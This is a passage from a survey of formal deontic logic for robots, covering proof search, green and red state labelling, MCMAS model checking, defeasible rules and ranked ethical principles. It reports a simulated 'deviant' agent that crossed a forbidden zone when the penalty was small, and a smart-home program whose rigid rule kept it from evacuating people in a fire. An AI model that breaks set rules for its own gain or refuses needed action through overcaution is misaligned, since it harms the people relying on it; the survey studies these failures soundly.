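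The remaining threat is that humans may be unable to formulate ethical principles for some of the work robots will do, which would leave nothing to formalise. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this and conclude that engineers should not build robots for life-or-death situations in which ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English (or another natural language). This advice would make sense even to someone who rejected the rest of their programme.

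### Proof search that always ends

The 2005 encoding in Athena could verify a proof that someone had written, but Lyon and van Berkel note that it did not specify a search that was certain to stop, construct explicit proofs by itself, or give an explanation when no proof was found. Their 2024 algorithm does all three for the logic of the dominance ought. Murakami had already shown that the logic is decidable, using an argument about finite models. Lyon and van Berkel present their algorithm as the first to decide it by searching for proofs.

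The algorithm assumes that the formula in question is false somewhere in a model and works out what else that model must contain. Each step adds a new point, a link between two points in the same choice, or a formula that must be false at one of the points. If every way of continuing ends in a contradiction, the steps read in reverse are a proof. If one way of continuing leaves nothing more to add, it describes a finite counter-model, a concrete situation in which the formula is false. The user gets either a proof or a counter-model, and can check it by hand.

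A naive proof search can run forever on a formula as small as ◇[α cstit: p] ∨ ◇[β cstit: q], for two agents with at most two choices each. The formula is not a theorem, since α may be unable to guarantee p and β unable to guarantee q. But to make it false, the search has to add a point where α's choice fails to guarantee p, then one where β's choice fails to guarantee q, and each new point requires the same additions again. The algorithm therefore records how each point arose. When a new point has exactly the same formulas and optimality marks as one of its ancestors, the algorithm stops extending that branch and reuses the ancestor. Such a repeat must eventually occur because the original formula has only finitely many parts.

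The hospital code O does not guarantee the best outcome, even with full compliance. A counter-model needs only four points, one for each combination of the robots' choices. Delivering the medication is R2's only optimal choice, while both of R1's choices are optimal because O gives it no duty. At the point where R1 ends life support and R2 delivers the medication, both robots have complied fully and the outcome is (−!). An overseer who looks at this point can see which rule is missing. O* does not guarantee the best outcome without the premise of compliance, and the counter-model is a ward in which R1 has a duty to keep life support on but ends it.

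Lyon and van Berkel propose three uses for the procedure, and illustrate each with a single agent to keep the proofs readable.

- Duty checking determines which duties an agent has, given a set of norms and facts.
- Compliance checking determines whether a choice that the agent is considering would satisfy those norms.
- Joint fulfilment checking determines whether the agent can still satisfy all its duties together.

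In their first case, Yara has borrowed a hammer and promised to return it before noon, and her duty is to arrive by then. Walking guarantees that she arrives in time, so it complies with her duty, but it does not follow that she ought to walk. In a counter-model, she also has a car that would get her there in time, and walking and driving are both optimal. If she could be on time only by walking, then walking would be a duty. If it were already settled that she will be late, this would contradict her having the duty to arrive before noon, because in this logic an agent never has a duty that it cannot fulfil.

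These checks use proof search to decide whether a formula holds in every model, whereas model checking tests whether a duty holds in a particular one. Proof search therefore suits a designer who has a code but no detailed model of the ward. Other work on mechanised deontic logic is also meant for people who examine arguments. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023), for example, uses a computer encoding to examine Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", a puzzle in population ethics.

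The search is guaranteed to end, but it can take a long time. Lyon and van Berkel cite results from 2008 on stit logic without deontic operators. With one agent, deciding it is NP-complete, as hard as many familiar scheduling and packing problems. With several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can handle every case in time that grows only as a power of the formula's length. Adding duties cannot make the problem easier. These are worst cases, and short formulas like the hospital codes may take very little time, but Lyon and van Berkel concede that such methods may not be the best choice when a machine has to decide fast. An overseer checking a code before the robots start work can wait much longer for an answer than R2 can while its patient is in pain.

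## How are forbidden acts and harmful states marked so that a machine can exclude them?

Looking up a label is much faster than searching for a proof. If designers label the bad states of a system and the forbidden steps between states in advance, a robot can check each step's label before taking that step. Labels also remove the need for the values that Horty's dominance ought depends on, because designers only have to decide whether an outcome is acceptable.

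### One constant for everything that can go wrong

The logical basis dates from the 1950s, when Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger showed how to define obligation in terms of necessity. Anderson added a single constant, V, to an ordinary logic of necessity. V is true wherever there is a violation. It ought to be that A if every state without A is a state of violation:

OA = □(¬A → V).

Kanger used the opposite constant, Q, which is true wherever all the norms are met, and defined OA as □(Q → A). The two definitions are equivalent if Q is ¬V. Here □ covers every state of the system, not only the histories through one moment.

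The axioms of SDL follow if at least one state is free of violation (◇¬V). If OA and O¬A were both true, there would be a violation in every state where A is false and in every state where A is true, leaving no state free of violation. As in SDL, OA does not imply A, because V may be true in the actual state.

John-Jules Meyer's dynamic deontic logic (1988) applies the same constant to acts. It borrows an operator from the logic of computer programs: [α]A is true in a state if A holds in every state that performing α there can lead to. An act is forbidden if performing it leads to a violation, and obligatory if not performing it does:

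- F(α) = [α]V
- O(α) = [not-α]V

*A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) repeats an objection that several logicians have made to this definition. Someone with an overdue debt is already in a state of violation. Paying her taxes leaves the debt overdue, so it leads to a violation and counts as forbidden. The same is true of giving flowers to a neighbour or paying back part of the debt. Likewise, a robot that has spilled acid would be forbidden to call for help, because the acid would still be on the floor after the call.

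Meyer's definition also permits too much risk. Leaving the steam valve open injures the technician only if she enters, so [α]V is false and the act is permissible. The definition forbids only acts that make harm certain, as does the rule that a robot must not see to it that the technician is injured.

### Green and red states for each agent

A single constant V does not show which agent is at fault for a violation. In *Deontic Interpreted Systems* (2003), Lomuscio and Sergot therefore label each agent's states separately. An agent's local state is all the information available to it, such as its variables and the messages it has received. A global state combines every agent's local state with a state of the environment. Designers divide each agent's local states into green states, which its specification allows, and red states, which it does not.

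The formula Oᵢ A is true if A holds in every global state in which agent i is in a green local state. With a constant gᵢ for "agent i is in a green state", this is Kanger's definition with an agent's name attached:

Oᵢ A = □(gᵢ → A).

In Lomuscio and Sergot's logic, Oᵢ A means that A holds whenever agent i works correctly. They warn against reading it as "it is obligatory for i that A". If the lights in a ward are on in every state of the model, then Oᵢ(the lights are on) is true even of a robot that cannot reach the switch. The formula also has the same truth value in every state, because the states that count as green, or correct, for an agent don't depend on the current state. Two agents' specifications can also be incompatible, since Oᵢ A and Oⱼ ¬A can both be true if i and j never work correctly at the same time.

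The labels are most useful in combination with knowledge. Agent i knows that A, written Kᵢ A, if A is true in every global state compatible with i's current local state. Lomuscio and Sergot add an operator, K̂ᵢʲ A, for what i knows on the assumption that j is working correctly. K̂ᵢʲ A is true if A is true in every global state that i cannot tell apart from the actual one and in which j is not red.

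Their example is the bit transmission problem. A sender s wants to pass one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver r over a channel that may lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until it has the bit and then keeps sending acknowledgements. If both follow this protocol, a sender that has received an acknowledgement (recack) knows that the receiver knows the bit:

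recack → Kₛ(Kᵣ(bit = 0) ∨ Kᵣ(bit = 1)).

Now suppose that the receiver may acknowledge a bit it never received. The model gets an extra red local state for a receiver that has done so. A sender that has an acknowledgement is in the same local state whether or not the receiver has the bit, so the sender no longer knows that the receiver has the bit, and the formula is false. The formula becomes true again if K̂ₛʳ replaces Kₛ, because discarding the states in which the receiver is red leaves the sender with only states in which the receiver has the bit.

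The receiver also enters a red state if it fails to acknowledge a bit it has received. This fault is harmless because any acknowledgement that does arrive is still reliable, so the original formula stays true.

| Fault in the receiver | After an acknowledgement, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit | The sender knows this on the assumption that the receiver works correctly |
|---|---|---|
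| May fail to acknowledge the bit | true | true |
| May acknowledge a bit it never received | false | true |

"Red" therefore means a departure from the specification, which may or may not do harm. The last column also needs care, because K̂ₛʳ A can be true when A is false. After a false acknowledgement, the sender stops transmitting and the receiver never gets the bit. If the bit was an instruction to close a steam valve, the valve stays open.

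Lomuscio and Sergot also consider a third agent, a controller that blocks false acknowledgements before they reach the channel. The sender then knows, on the assumption that the controller works correctly, that the receiver has the bit. The sender must still trust the controller, but this may be easier than trusting the receiver because the controller has only one simple task.

### Checking the labels by machine

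Lomuscio and Sergot found such calculations tedious and error-prone to do by hand, even for small examples. *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking* (Raimondi and Lomuscio, 2005) automated them in a program called MCMAS, which Imperial College London distributes as open-source software. The user describes each agent's local states, its possible actions, the rules for how its state changes, and which of its states are green. MCMAS then tests a formula such as Oᵢ A in four steps.

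1. It encodes every local state as a string of binary digits. The sender's four local states need two digits, and the six of a receiver that may send false acknowledgements need three.
2. It represents sets of states as Boolean formulas, and stores these as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that merge the repeated parts of a truth table. The table for a ∧ (b ∨ c) has eight lines, but its diagram needs only three decision points.
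3. Starting from the initial states, it adds every state that the system can reach in one more step, until there are no new ones.
4. It collects the reachable states where A is false. If agent i is green in any of them, Oᵢ A is false; otherwise it is true.

With the diagrams, a program can handle far more states than it could list one by one. Raimondi and Lomuscio tested both faulty receivers and got the results in the table above. They also tested the dining cryptographers protocol, in which diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill without learning who. Each diner announces whether two coin tosses matched, and the payer announces the opposite of what he sees. In one version, the first diner can break the protocol by saying the opposite of what he should. Another diner then no longer knows what the honest protocol would have told him, but still knows it on the assumption that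 the other two work correctly.

*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2009) describes a complete rebuild of the program that is several orders of magnitude faster. The 2005 sizes below count states and the links between them, while the 2009 sizes count only possible states.

| System | Version | Size of model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit transmission with faults | 2005 | 4 × 10⁶ | 0.05 seconds |
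| 3 cryptographers | 2005 | 7 × 10¹³ | 1.2 seconds |
| 7 cryptographers | 2005 | 2 × 10³¹ | 649 seconds |
| 8 cryptographers | 2005 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 9,644 seconds |
| 10 cryptographers | 2009 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 1 second |
| 18 cryptographers | 2009 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,959 seconds |

The jump between seven and eight cryptographers in 2005 happened because the software failed to find a compact diagram in reasonable time. Building the model took 9,643 of the 9,644 seconds, and checking the formula took one. The formulas timed in 2009 were about knowledge and did not contain Oᵢ, but there is a theoretical reason to expect Oᵢ to add little. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, checking formulas about time, knowledge and correct behaviour is PSPACE-complete, as is checking formulas about time alone, so the memory required need not grow faster than some power of the size of the description.

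When a formula fails, MCMAS can often produce a counterexample that shows the designer how the system reaches the bad state. Lomuscio and colleagues list uses in web services, networking protocols and security protocols, so this is evidence about models of software rather than robots at work.

### Colouring the steps as well as the states

Oᵢ A concerns what is true while an agent works correctly, but a robot choosing its next move needs a way to determine which moves are allowed. Marek Sergot and Robert Craven developed the language nC+ for this. Its predecessor, C+, describes the effects of actions and which facts persist over time. In nC+, designers can also write rules that colour states and transitions (single steps from one state to another) green or red.

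Every model in nC+ has to satisfy one constraint, the green-green-green rule: a green transition from a green state must end in a green state. Equivalently, a transition from a green state to a red one must itself be red. If 0:A means that A is true at the start of a transition and 1:A that it is true at the end, the rule is

(0:¬redstate ∧ 1:redstate) → redstep.

This keeps the plausible part of Meyer's definition and avoids the absurd result about debts. A debtor who pays her taxes starts in a red state, so the rule does not apply to her and the payment can be green.

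Kulicki and colleagues, who include Craven and Sergot, show how general norms determine the colours. In their example, an agent has agreed to finish some building work by a deadline. If it acts safely, it either finishes on time or misses the deadline. If it acts unsafely, either of these may happen, or there may be an accident. The norms forbid unsafe acts, accidents, and unfinished work after the deadline. The model gets the most permissive colouring that satisfies these norms, so nothing is red unnecessarily. All three unsafe transitions are red. The norm about acts leaves both safe transitions green, but the green-green-green rule turns the one that misses the deadline red, so the only green transition left is the one where the agent acts safely and finishes on time.

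The rule guarantees that if a system starts in a green state and takes only green transitions, it never enters a red state. The first transition ends in a green state, so the second starts in one, and so on.

But a robot chooses an action and cannot choose which of that action's possible transitions occurs. In the building example, it can choose to act safely but cannot then control whether it finishes the work. Kulicki and colleagues derive an obligation to act safely and finish the work, even though no action available to the agent ensures both. Horty's logic would rule out such an obligation. To apply the guarantee to a robot, a designer has to treat any action with a possible red transition as forbidden, which in this example would rule out every action.

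A robot can also run out of green transitions. For example, a delivery robot may be one metre from a glass door and moving too fast to stop within two metres. Nothing is broken yet, so its state may be green, but every transition from there leads to a collision. The green-green-green rule colours the last transition red, but by then the robot cannot avoid it. The designer has to work backwards, marking as red every state from which the robot has no safe action, then the transitions into those states, and repeating until no colours change. This is easy in a finite model, but the rule does not do it automatically.

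### Green acts with a red result

The colours of a whole system can also differ from those of its members. Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, describes two agents, which may be robots, at either end of a table with a vase on it. If one lifts its end and the other does not, the table tilts and the vase falls and breaks. Sergot's models distinguish each agent's part in a transition, which he calls its strand. Suppose a designer colours these strands separately. Lifting the table and standing still are each harmless in themselves, so both acts are green for both robots, but a broken vase is a red state.

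| | Robot b lifts (green) | Robot b stands still (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot a lifts (green) | table rises level: green | vase breaks: red |
| Robot a stands still (green) | vase breaks: red | nothing happens: green |

If robot a lifts and robot b stands still, the system goes from a green state to a red one, so the green-green-green rule makes the whole transition red, even though neither robot has done anything red. Sergot leaves open whether the breakage is brought about by the robot that lifted, the one that did not, both collectively, or neither. In Horty's sense, neither robot alone sees to it that the vase breaks, because the other could have saved it by acting differently.

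Labelling each robot's acts separately can exclude the breakage only if both robots must lift or both must stand still. Any other combination of permissions leaves the robots a permitted way to tilt the table. Choosing between these two rules requires a convention or a duty that belongs to the pair. A controller that can observe both robots could instead use the colour of the whole transition, and allow them either to lift together or to stand still together.

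For safety-critical systems, Lomuscio and Sergot suggest that one could count a global state as correct only if every agent is in a green local state. This standard would still count the state with the broken vase as correct, since both robots are working as specified. They acknowledge that a sound notion of global correctness may sometimes be unrelated to the agents' local states. The vase is such a case, so the system's designer has to label the harm itself as well as the robots' faults.

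### What two colours leave out

Each label takes one binary digit, so a program can store and compare huge sets of labelled states with little memory and computation. But the labels don't distinguish one red state from another. Kulicki and colleagues return to the debtor, who now owes £20,000 and has £10,000 to spend. She can buy a car or pay off half the debt. She is in a red state now and will be in one after either act, because some of the debt will still be overdue. Both transitions are green, although paying off half the debt is plainly better.

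Kulicki and colleagues consider a further rule for recovery. If a green transition leads from a red state to a green one, any transition from that red state to another red state is red. This rule would require a robot to clean up a spill completely if it could do so in one step. It gives the debtor no guidance, since she can't reach a green state in one step. She needs a separate norm requiring her to pay what she can.

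A red label does not record why a state is bad either. In the building example, a missed deadline and an accident are both red, so a robot that had to risk one or the other could not use the colours to choose the missed deadline. A designer can record the reasons with a separate constant for each norm, such as one for deadlines and one for accidents. One version in Sergot and Craven's line of work also orders states by how well they comply with the stated norms. But an order based only on the number of norms violated would rank two missed deadlines as worse than one fatal accident, so someone also has to decide which norms matter more.

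## Which duty wins when a robot's duties conflict?

A nurse orders a hospital robot to bring her a box of dressings within two minutes. The only route quick enough runs along a corridor where a patient has fallen, and the robot would injure him if it drove through. The long way round takes five minutes. The robot ought to obey the nurse and ought not to injure the patient, but it can't do both.

In Horty's logic these two duties cannot both hold, because the robot cannot fulfil both. Someone therefore has to rank them before the logic can be used to determine what the robot ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues allowed for such conflicts in 2006 by requiring robots to perform their obligatory acts "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions", but none of their hospital codes gives one robot conflicting duties.

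A designer can rank a robot's duties by assigning values to outcomes, by stating a priority between rules, or by ordering the principles used to compare plans. Each method can keep the robot out of the corridor, but they differ in the mistakes a designer is likely to make and in what the robot does after such a mistake.

### Asimov's laws

The best-known ranking of a robot's duties comes from Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942). In the story, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with this first law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. Under these laws the hospital robot would have to take the long way round, because the ban on injury comes before the duty to obey.

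Bringsjord and colleagues use the laws as an example of an ethical code, but offer a formula only for the first. In Horty's notation it is

∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙[x cstit: ¬p])).

For every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not hold. The formula has no clause about inaction and none of the "except where" clauses, which belong to the other two laws.

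Without a clause about inaction, the formula is too strong. A robot that stands by while someone else injures the patient has not ruled out the injury, so the formula already covers inaction, and does so without limit. Because a robot can only have duties it is able to fulfill, every robot would have to be able to rule out every injury to every human. If a human could fall on even one staircase that no robot can reach, the formula is false.

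The weaker ban, ⊙[x cstit: ¬[x cstit: p]], would let a robot stand by whenever the injury might still not happen. To cover inaction properly, a designer could add a duty to prevent any injury that the robot is able to prevent:

◇[x cstit: ¬p] → ⊙[x cstit: ¬p].

But this rule can conflict with itself. If two patients fall at opposite ends of a ward, and the robot can catch either but not both, the rule gives it a duty to catch each of them. Ranking the three laws doesn't help, because both duties come from the first law.

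The exceptions cause a different difficulty, because in ordinary logic each one has to be written into the conditions of its rule. The duty to obey would become "if a human orders q, and q involves no injury, then the robot ought to see to it that q." The robot would then have to prove that no injury will follow before it could derive any duty to obey. The third law would need conditions covering both of the others, and adding a new law at the top would mean rewriting every law below it.

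### Ranking by values

Suppose the designer gives each outcome a value instead of writing laws. An outcome starts at 10 points and loses 2 if the dressings are late and 10 if the robot injures the patient. Driving along the corridor then scores 0 and going round scores 8, so under the dominance ought the robot ought to go round. The designer's values resolve the conflict before the logic is applied. The result also leaves out the nurse's order, so it does not show that the robot has disobeyed her or owes her an explanation.

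This ranking holds only for small numbers of orders. If the robot is carrying supplies for six nurses, each with her own deadline, going round the patient incurs 12 penalty points and injuring him incurs 10, so the robot ought to drive through him. To reproduce Asimov's order, the penalty for an injury has to exceed the combined penalty for all the orders the robot could disobey at once, and the designer has to know that total in advance. This flexibility is an advantage to anyone who thinks six late deliveries of blood could outweigh a bruise. But an overseer has to work out from the penalties whether safety comes before obedience.

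### Rules that override other rules

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) makes the ranking explicit and lets a rule have exceptions without listing them. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) sets out a version with rules for obligation and for permission. For example, "Order ⇒_O Pay" means that a customer who sends a purchase order is normally obliged to pay, and "Order, Creditor ⇒_P ¬Pay" means that the customer is normally permitted not to pay if the vendor owes them the same amount.

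A theory in DDL has three parts, (F, R, >).

- F is a set of facts, such as "the patient is in the corridor". The facts must not contradict one another.
- R is a set of rules. The conclusion of a strict rule (→) always follows from its conditions. The conclusion of a defeasible rule (⇒) follows unless another rule prevents it. A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion and never supports one.
- The superiority relation > states which rule wins when two rules conflict. As *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* defines it in 2012, the relation must contain no cycles, and it matters only between rules with opposite conclusions.

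A defeasible conclusion is provable when at least one rule for it applies and every rule for the opposite conclusion fails. An opposing rule fails if one of its conditions is not provable, or if it is weaker than some applicable rule on the other side. An obligation and a permission can oppose each other, as when a robot is prohibited from using the corridor but also permitted to use it. A permission to use the corridor does not conflict with a permission not to use it.

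The conflict in the hospital needs two rules and one priority:

- a₁: patient_in_corridor ⇒_O ¬use_corridor
- a₂: urgent_order ⇒_O use_corridor
- a₁ > a₂

Both rules apply. The only attack on a₁ comes from a₂, which is weaker, so a₁ is undefeated. The duty to stay out of the corridor is therefore provable, and the duty to use it is not. Once someone helps the patient away, a₁ no longer applies and the duty to use the corridor follows, with no change to the rules. The priority has an effect only when the two rules have exactly opposite conclusions. The nurse asked only for dressings, so the designer first has to turn her order into a rule that requires using the corridor.

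If the designer forgets to write a₁ > a₂, neither duty is provable. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires emergency vehicles to enter. With no priority between the rules, an ambulance has no duty either to enter or to stay out. Both are weakly permitted, meaning that neither is provably forbidden. In the hospital, the same omission would make taking the corridor weakly permitted. A robot that may do anything not provably forbidden could then drive over the patient, whereas one that needs explicit, or strong, permission would stay where it is.

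A designer also has to choose the right kind of rule for an exception. Governatori and colleagues consider a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. If the exception is written as a stronger obligation rule, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn. Writing it as a defeater or a permission rule lifts the ban without creating a new duty.

Two opposing rules in DDL do not make everything provable, as a contradiction does in classical logic, but contradictory facts from sensors still need separate treatment. Governatori and colleagues show that the time needed to compute all of a theory's conclusions grows only in proportion to the theory's size. Their operator O does not name an agent, so in a system with several robots, the rules would have to name the robots in their conclusions.

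### Robot laws for a planner that predicts

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) used DDL to restrict a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube 9 centimetres wide across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 centimetres wide, to the cell opposite its starting point. The direct route often leads through the centre cell, which is normally off limits. Each agent attempted 50 variations of each of eight tasks, for a total of 400 runs.

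The planner gets information about the cube only through a camera. To evaluate possible pushes, it uses a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the scene will be like after a push. Smaller networks called probes estimate the cube's position from these predictions, and DDL determines which predicted positions are illegal. The planner builds a tree of plans up to three pushes long, carries out the first push of the best plan, and plans again.

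The rulebook bans the cube from the centre (R2), permits it to enter when a sign is green (R4), and gives R4 priority over R2. When the sign is yellow, the cube must visit a checkpoint. The sign then turns red if the cube has already been through the centre, and green otherwise. When the sign is red, one rule requires the cube to be in the centre while R2 requires it to stay out, and neither rule has priority. Being in the centre and being out of it then both count as permitted, and a further rule requires the cube not to move when both are permitted. The designers deliberately left the conflict unresolved to make the cube stop, which is much safer than leaving it free to be in or out of the centre.

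Three agents used the same planner and differed in how they treated a push that they predicted would be illegal.

| Agent | Treatment of a predicted violation | Cube reached the goal | Obeyed the ban on the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | ignores it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | adds a fixed cost, equal to half a cell of progress | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Social | rejects the push | 66.2% | 65.5% |

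The deviant agent ranks its options by values, while the social agent treats the law's verdict as final. With the penalty set at this level, the deviant agent broke the rule and went through the centre in more than half its runs. A higher penalty would presumably have made it more obedient. The social agent reached the goal less often, largely because any accidental violation turned the sign red and froze the agent.

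The priority between R4 and R2 had a clear effect. When the social agent could push the cube into the centre, it did so in 7.4% of decisions while the sign forbade it and in 53.5% while the sign allowed it. Waldner and colleagues also added a rule mid-run requiring the cube to return to its starting cell, and it did so in 329 of 400 runs.

Most of the social agent's violations came from poor perception. Under the full rulebook it complied in 64.7% of runs, but a version that used the cube's true position complied in 93%. The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average, and by at least 19 centimetres, more than a whole cell, in the worst 1% of pushes. Compliance rose to 88.7% when the planner allowed for these errors by treating the cube as slightly larger than it was.

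Compliance also depended on what "in the centre cell" means. The social agent obeyed R2 in 65.5% of runs if no part of the cube may enter the cell, but in 94.8% of the same runs if only its midpoint must stay out. Both readings fit the same rule with the same priority, so an overseer who approved the rulebook would still not know which one the robot was following.

The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push, so the logic barely slows the robot when the rulebook is this small. These results come from a simulated arm, and Waldner and colleagues expect a physical one to fail in further ways.

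### Choosing the least bad plan

A decade earlier, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, ranked principles rather than rules and used the ranking to compare whole plans for an unmanned aircraft. An earlier version, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, assumes that the aircraft's ordinary plans are safe and legal. If none of these works, the program that makes the aircraft's decisions requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might violate, and the program uses the ranking to pick the most ethical plan.

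1. Find the gravest principle that each plan might violate, and prefer the plan for which this is less grave.
2. If two plans are equal in this respect, prefer the one with fewer violations of that rank.
3. If they are still equal, compare their violations at the next rank down, and so on.

For the hospital robot, the list would rank "do not injure people" above "obey orders". The robot therefore goes round, which violates the lower principle, rather than using the corridor, which violates the higher one. This needs no rule about corridors, but the planner has to predict that the short route would injure the patient.

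In one test case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Plan | What the aircraft might hit or damage, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | the manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left. Continuing would put only one principle at risk instead of two, but that principle ranks highest, and the options are compared by gravity first and by number second.

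Dennis and colleagues then used model checking to prove that the program selects the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that if the program selects a plan that violates a principle, all the other options were worse. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) also reports that the program never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one.

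The proof concerns the program that makes the choice. In the early prototype, the planner that supplied the labels was a stand-in written for each test case. If a real planner failed to detect people in a field, the aircraft could land on them without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also does not establish whether the ranking is good.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how designers can test a ranking against cases where they know the right answer. In their emergency landing example, the aircraft ranked people first, then animals, then the aircraft, then property. The possible landing sites were an empty field, a public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. Model checking covered every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

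Dennis and Fisher also report a test of Asimov's laws for a robot that can intercept a person walking towards danger. The laws ranked the robot's possible tasks, partly by how far each would keep the person from the danger. The model checker tried every combination of rankings for two or three tasks. Whenever the robot chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second. Because this method compares tasks by degree, it can handle two people in danger better than the plain first law can, provided that someone decides how to compare the danger to each.

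### An order to rescue one victim

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulated a search-and-rescue vehicle whose duties to several people conflict. The vehicle moved on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, each of whom it had to reach within 45 units of time. A user assigned it one victim, but it could carry two and might come within five cells of another victim on the way. Each grid had five square hazard zones, 4 cells wide, which a norm forbade the vehicle to enter. They tested five versions of the vehicle on the same 1,000 scenarios.

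The utilitarian version ranks by values. It turns aside for an extra victim if this increases

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time.

A rescue earns 100 points, so the small deduction for hazards rarely affects the decision. The deontic version obeys the ban on hazard zones and otherwise follows its assignment. The utilitarian-deontic version makes extra rescues that increase U, but only outside the hazard zones. The dutiful version adds the condition that it must still be able to reach its assigned victim in time. It therefore puts the ban first, the assignment second and extra rescues last. The table gives the results when crossing a hazard zone caused no delay.

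| Version | Avoids hazard zones | Makes extra rescues | Protects the assigned rescue | Completed the assigned rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100.0% |
| Utilitarian | no | yes | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | yes | no | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful vehicle turned down some extra rescues but saved more people overall than the utilitarian-deontic one, 1.54 per run against 1.36. This is weaker evidence against weighing outcomes than it may seem, because the formula for U covers events only up to the next pick-up. A vehicle that uses it can therefore abandon a victim it would have saved with a better forecast. The result does support putting an accepted task above new opportunities when a robot cannot predict far ahead.

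When each step into a hazard zone took five extra units of time, the amoral vehicle completed 72.6% of its assigned rescues and the deontic one completed 81.3%. Without the delay, the ban on hazard zones only prevented rescues. The amoral vehicle saved every assigned victim, while the deontic one lost 189 in 1,000. The five zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so most of the 189 were probably inside one, where the deontic vehicle would not go.

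### When a minor duty outranks a serious one

The lost victims illustrate a general objection to fixed rankings. If one duty always comes before another, the slightest breach of the higher duty outweighs the worst breach of the lower one. Dennis and colleagues state that their program considers only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly. With animals ranked above property, the aircraft would destroy itself and a power line to avoid the risk of a minor injury to a sheep.

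Dennis and Fisher found a similar fault in their own smart-home program. During a fire at night, the house should have turned on the lights and told people to leave. Their safety was worth 10 points, and using electricity for the lights was worth minus 1. But the program followed a version of the doctrine of double effect, under which nothing bad may be a means to something good. People needed light to see their way out, so the electricity made the lights a bad means to a good end, and the house did not evacuate anyone. The developers had not foreseen this and at first could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a result of the lights being on rather than a means. This would save the people in the house, but the program would still reject any other rescue that depended on a small harm.

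One reply is to keep the order fixed but make the principles more specific. "Do not injure people" could become separate bans on killing, serious injury and bruising, with the loss of a power line ranked among them. Dennis and colleagues' method allows this, since it replaces general principles with specific ones for each phase of a flight. But however specific the principles are, a robot following a fixed order would still commit any number of less serious violations to avoid a single more serious one.

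With DDL, a designer could apply a narrower remedy by adding a rule, stronger than a₁, that permits using the corridor when the order is for a defibrillator and the robot would do no more than brush against the patient. The ban still defeats ordinary orders, and an overseer can see exactly when the new rule overrides it. But the designer has to think of the case beforehand. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal to verify an AI system's ethics throughout its development, likewise leaves the order of priorities configurable and attaches explanations to how it resolves conflicts.

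Three of the four people who wrote the 2016 paper on the aircraft now argue for a ranking that changes with the circumstances. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) starts from an order like Asimov's, with safety first, human goals second and efficiency third. But they think the safety of the user, of other people and of the machine itself may each matter most at different times. For example, a rescue robot has to stay in working order to reach survivors in a collapsed building. A robot with such a ranking must also recognise which situation it is in, and a mistake about that can reverse the order of its duties. If the aircraft used such a ranking, the proof about it would have to cover that judgement too.

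They also propose letting users override some refusals. A user could override a refusal that protects only the user, or one based on law, ethics or manners, if the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it. A user could override a refusal that protects the machine or its efficiency only in an emergency, and could not override one that protects bystanders. Under this scheme the nurse could not order the robot through the patient. Other cases depend on how the designer classifies the refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues mention an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is wrong. A user could override this if it is classed as an ethical refusal, but not if the designer counts fraud as a danger to other people.

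For a robot that works near people, stated exceptions to a fixed order seem the best of these remedies. If designers fail to foresee an exception, the robot will be too cautious, whereas a wrong weight or a misread situation can make it dangerous. But too much caution can also kill, as the example of the house that did not evacuate shows, so designers need to test the exceptions in both emergencies and everyday work.

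### Grades of acts

Bringsjord has also proposed an "ethical hierarchy" for robots and people, which ranks acts rather than duties. It runs from forbidden acts through neutral and obligatory ones to heroic acts, which go beyond duty. He argues that meeting their legal obligations is not enough for robots, and that nearly all current deontic logics cannot express the full range of moral categories. SDL, for example, cannot distinguish a heroic act from a neutral one, since it is permissible either to do or to omit both.

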